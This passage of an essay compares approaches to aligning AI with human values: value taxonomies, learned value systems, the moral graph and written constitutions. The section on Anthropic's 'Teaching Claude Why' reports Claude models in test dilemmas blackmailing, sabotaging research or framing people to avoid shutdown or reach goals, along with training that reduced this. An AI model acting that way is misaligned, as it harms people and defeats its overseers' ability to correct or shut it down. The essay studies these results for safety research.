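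The properties are also easy to get wrong. The single parents wanted to discourage members who ask for more than they give, but the printed formula treats the first property as satisfied when requests outnumber offers, and the score rises with the ratio of requests to offers. If the maximum ratio is 5, asking five times for every offer earns the top score of 1, while asking once for every two offers earns −0.5. An app that followed the formula would therefore reward greed. A reader can at least find this mistake by checking one line, whereas in a reward model the same fault would be spread across a neural network's parameters.

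Properties can describe actions as well as outcomes, so unlike Sierra and colleagues' model, a taxonomy can penalise a lie directly.

At Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, Osman and d'Inverno are working with doctors on a system that gives staff feedback on how well their decisions match the hospital's values. Three doctors ranked justice first, then non-maleficence (not causing harm), autonomy and beneficence (preventing harm and providing benefits). Pain control, quality of life and cost efficiency also came up in discussions with doctors.

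A ranking of values doesn't settle how to trade them off. Suppose one plan fully satisfies justice, the top-ranked value, and nothing else, while a second fully satisfies the other three values but not justice. With importances of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the first plan's weighted total is 1 and the second's is 1.5. With importances of 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the totals are 1 and 0.6. Both sets of importances match the doctors' ranking, so which plan scores higher depends on the numbers chosen. The general model allows other ways of combining scores, but the worked-out version assumes that values share a common scale.

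The evidence for taxonomies consists of worked examples and discussions with the people who would use them. The discussions support the claim that one value can require different rules in different places, but they don't test whether an agent with a taxonomy makes choices that people find fairer.

### Learning what values mean and how much they matter

A designer who can't write the properties by hand can try to learn them. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people in a society largely agree about what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. Their system learns one reward for each value, shared by everyone, and a set of weights for each group of like-minded people. An agent acting for a group tries to maximise the sum of the rewards, weighted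 by that group's weights.

In one test environment, firefighters in a burning building can act on professionalism, which favours best practice, or on proximity, which favours saving lives above all else. Suppose waiting for equipment scores 0.6 for professionalism and −0.2 for proximity, while running in scores −0.5 and 0.9. A group that gives professionalism 70% of the weight and proximity 30% prefers waiting, by 0.36 to −0.08. A group with the opposite weights prefers running in, by 0.48 to 0.04. A single reward model trained on both groups would have to give each action one score.

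The training data are still comparisons. For each pair of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, a person says which is better overall by their own values and which does better on each value separately. The algorithm uses the answers as follows:

1. It fits a neural network to the answers about each value, and makes a first guess at the groups and their weights.
2. It puts each person in the group whose weights best predict that person's overall preferences.
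3. It adjusts the networks and weights to fit the answers better, using the Bradley-Terry model.
4. An agent practises in the environment with the current rewards. At intervals, the algorithm asks some people to compare trajectories from this practice, adds their answers to the data and returns to step 2.

The researchers ran the tests with simulated people, not human participants. They simulated 15 people with five sets of weights for the firefighters, and 28 people with 14 sets of weights for a car that had to balance reaching its destination, protecting pedestrians and avoiding bumpy roads. They compared the new method with an earlier version that asked no questions during practice, and with another method that asked questions but was not designed to find groups. The figures are averages over ten runs.

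| Result | No questions during practice | Rival method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall preferences predicted | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Car: overall preferences predicted | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Car: judgements about comfort predicted | 62.8% | 64.9% | 74.8% |
| Firefighters: largest loss of reward from using the learned behaviour | 46.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

In the firefighter results in the first column, the system predicted more than nine in ten preferences correctly, but its agents behaved so badly that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call them incompetent. The learned rewards did not generalise to the situations that the agents reached by pursuing those rewards. Asking people about the agents' own behaviour largely solved the problem. All three methods had a separate reward for each value, so separating the values was not enough to produce good behaviour in new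 situations.

The new method still simplified the society, finding four to six groups in the car environment, where the researchers had built in 14 sets of weights. In the firefighter environment, fewer than half of the learned groups had a policy exactly on the best available frontier, though most were close to it.

The method assumes that each person can rank all trajectories completely and transitively, both overall and on each value. It also assumes that overall preferences follow a weighted sum, which was true of the simulated people by design. Some reasonable preferences don't fit this form. Suppose three rescue plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. The balanced plan gets a total of 4 whatever the weights, while one of the others always gets at least 5. No group's agent would choose the balanced plan, even if everyone in the group thought neither value should be sacrificed.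 The researchers suggest studying non-linear and context-dependent value systems next.

Asking about each value separately provides information that an overall choice leaves out. The two financial advisers could agree that an undetectable lie is dishonest. If the comparisons included such a lie, the system could then learn that only one adviser gives honesty much weight.

### What people attend to when they choose

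A list of values can hide disagreement, because people use the same word for different things. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) therefore ask people what they pay attention to when they make a choice. They define a value as a set of these criteria, leaving out any that are only instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and look for one that is intimate. Intimacy belongs in the set because it is part of what the person values about the friendship, while being open is only a practical requirement.

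On this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One person attends to the strength of the evidence behind a claim, another to how a listener might misunderstand it, and a third to whether their own words feel true to who they are. An assistant could follow one of these values closely and still disappoint the people who hold the other two.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents this work as an example of "thick models of value". Such models restrict what counts as a value without specifying which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts the form of a sentence but not its message. A model might require a value to be part of living well, to come from real social practices, or to improve on an earlier value by correcting an omission. Edelman and colleagues want this structure to distinguish values from addictions and fads, to represent shared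 norms, and to help a system reason about new situations.

They also argue that preference learning already depends on a theory of values. Nobody can ask about every pair of options, so researchers have to select some. To find out whether a woman values integrity, they might ask about telling the truth when it is unkind, or keeping a promise under pressure. They would not group those questions unless they already had the concept of integrity. A defender of preferences could let an algorithm choose the comparisons it is least certain about. But the algorithm could choose only from the options it had, and it would be uncertain only about distinctions its model could represent.

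Klingefjord and colleagues tried their method on 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework, and the weapons that rioters used on 6 January 2021.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked participants what an assistant should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made and what had mattered to them at the time. It used the answers to write a "values card", a list of criteria that the participant could edit. For the abortion question, one criterion was whether the assistant could help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. Almost all participants (97%) ended up with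 a card.

To combine the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether those people had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow to the wiser value, labelled with the context in which it applied. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people judge A wiser than several other values, and C wiser than only A, C still inherits support from A.

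Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position in the graph. The researchers also looked for signs that the process gave weight to relevant experience. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgements came in, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. Because this is a single value expressed in about 13 conversations, it shows that values held by people with relevant experience can rise to the top, but not that they usually do.

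The graph contained only one small cycle, which is surprising for such divisive questions. This may be partly because the researchers prompted GPT-4 to write stories that made each change in values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants could answer "no" or "not sure", but someone who read a persuasive story about moving from value A to value B might have accepted an equally persuasive one about moving from B to A. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people.

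The researchers also tested whether the values applied beyond the questions that had prompted them. Participants saw cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and selected those they thought it would be wise to apply. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. This supports the idea that the values are general, but the researchers chose the cards partly for their similarity to the participant's own value, so cards from other questions appeared only if they already looked relevant.

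An assistant using the graph would identify the context at each point in a conversation, look up the top-ranked value for that context, and judge possible replies by the criteria on that value's card. The researchers demonstrated this by prompting GPT-4 during a conversation about a child who did not want to take Ritalin. They had not yet tested a model trained on the graph.

The method still relies on comparisons, though of values instead of replies, so it needs some familiar assumptions. Passing support along the arrows makes sense only if judgements of wisdom are roughly transitive, which the researchers say seems to hold for at least one step. Because a majority decides each arrow, the graph can also contain cycles like the one at the school. The researchers ignored the cycle they found, and for persistent conflicts they suggest voting or giving people separate models. One of their training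 proposals would convert the graph into ranked pairs of replies for a reward model, though each pair would come with a context and a standard that someone could inspect.

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Their main worked example is the moral graph, which three of the paper's contributors had created earlier. The paper therefore adds an argument for the method but no independent evidence that it works.

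### Written principles and their reasons

AI companies have mostly taken the simpler approach of writing down the values they want in ordinary language. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its assistant, Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe it as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and list several Claude models among its contributors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, say that the document has about 20,000 words and that Anthropic uses it both in training on examples and in reinforcement learning. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave.

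Training with a constitution can still use preferences. In the original method, Constitutional AI, a language model reads the constitution's principles and compares pairs of replies, and developers train on its choices. The data have the same form as people's comparisons, and the principles determine which reply the model should choose.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether teaching a model reasons improves its behaviour. Earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal, or avoid being shut down, by doing something seriously wrong. The paper compares different kinds of training data meant to prevent this behaviour. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

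| Additional training data | Rate of wrongdoing |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A set nearly three times as large, with ethical reasoning | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The assistant resists temptation in all the examples behind the second, third and fourth rows. To get replies with more reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and be open about its uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The resulting replies were more likely to discuss why the wrong action was wrong instead of ignoring it.

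The advice examples are a stronger test of generalisation because they are much less like the evaluation. The user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, whereas in the evaluation the assistant has to act. The advice examples also needed only 3 million tokens (fragments of text), compared with about 85 million for the larger set. Most of the difference came from the final rewrite, in which Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and revised each reply.

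These results support teaching reasons, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons, because a rewrite guided by the constitution can also change the advice itself, its tone and its level of detail. A cleaner experiment would keep each recommendation the same and pair it with a good reason, an irrelevant reason or no reason.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. With a large enough set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its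 training. The researchers say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested scenarios.

*MoralReason* (2025) added reasoning in the style of utilitarianism, deontology (an ethics of duties) and virtue ethics to 680 morally ambiguous scenarios, then used reinforcement learning to train models to apply a given framework. On new scenarios, the score for following the framework rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. This shows that a model can learn to apply a moral theory to new cases, but not that people would endorse its answers.

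*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It tested models on sorting situations by the moral concern involved, such as respect for authority, and found that they did much worse on new cases than on training cases. The paper suggests that this is because language models learn which texts resemble each other, while two situations can involve the same moral concern and share almost no wording. If so, a model is likely to classify a new case correctly only if the training data included a similarly worded one. The results may differ from MoralReason's because the models there learned reasoning rather than labels, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

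### The objection to free text

Edelman and colleagues object that a written principle leaves its most important words open to interpretation. Suppose a student asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful doesn't specify whether to give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and the assistant may interpret it differently in the next case. Adding "but be safe" after an accident could make the assistant refuse to give any medical advice. When something goes wrong, developers also can't easily tell whether the model misinterpreted "helpful", "safe" or the relation between them.

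Collecting principles from the public can make this worse, because vague statements attract broad agreement. One such exercise produced the principle that "the AI should be fun". Edelman and colleagues add that a system given free text cannot separate a political slogan from the value behind it.

The objection is strongest against short lists. A long document can explain why helpfulness matters, which rules out some interpretations, and Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that models can apply such explanations in new situations. Structured models also need interpretation. One criterion on the values cards is whether the assistant can encourage someone to make their own choice "without imposing any other agenda", and a language model still has to decide what counts as imposing. A taxonomy eventually produces a formula, but the formula can express the opposite of what people meant.

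Giving values an explicit structure lets people check how a model interprets them. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a model might interpret a vague word like "wise" well enough to behave well in many contexts. They object that nobody could then know which values it was applying, or whether these were better than the average of its training data.

### Tests against preference-based models

The studies of these four approaches measured different things, often against different alternatives.

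| Approach | Evidence from | Compared with | Evidence on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value taxonomies | App users and doctors | No other method | None |
| Learned value systems | Simulated people | Other methods with a reward for each value | New comparisons and behaviour in simulated environments |
| Moral graph | 500 Americans | A public process for writing a constitution | Judgements about whether values apply to other questions |
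| Principles with reasons | Claude models | The same models with other training data | Behaviour in unfamiliar dilemmas |

Very few studies directly compare value-based and preference-based agents on unseen moral choices, and none of the studies described here does so fully. A full test would train one agent on a model of a group's values and another only on the same people's rankings, then give both new options like the advisers' undetectable lie.

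The closest thing to it is a minor result in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. When they selected training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, wrongdoing fell even less than when they selected examples in which the assistant simply resisted temptation. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for this setting. Critics of preference learning would predict this, but a developer could respond by collecting comparisons from the new setting. The better filter was a language model that checked whether the assistant had given in, and it did not contain a rich model of values either.

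On every relevant question about whether the process was fair and reflected what they cared about, participants rated the moral graph above a process in which people vote on short statements for a constitution. But neither process learns from rankings of replies, and the survey measured satisfaction with the process, not an agent's behaviour. MoralReason measured behaviour on new cases, but its reported gains are over the models' own earlier scores.

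A fair test would have to use the same amount of human effort for both methods. Five hundred interviews of about 15 minutes take roughly 125 hours, enough time for people to make about 15,000 comparisons at 30 seconds each. A reward model trained on that many well-chosen comparisons might do better than critics expect, especially if it starts from a language model that already encodes a lot about how people use moral words.

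The researchers would also need a standard of success that doesn't favour either side. Scoring the agents on how often they predict people's immediate choices would favour the preference model, while scoring them on how well they follow the values people stated in interviews would favour the model of explicit values. The researchers could instead ask people to judge both agents' decisions after hearing the arguments and seeing the consequences, but they would again have to decide whose reflection counts.
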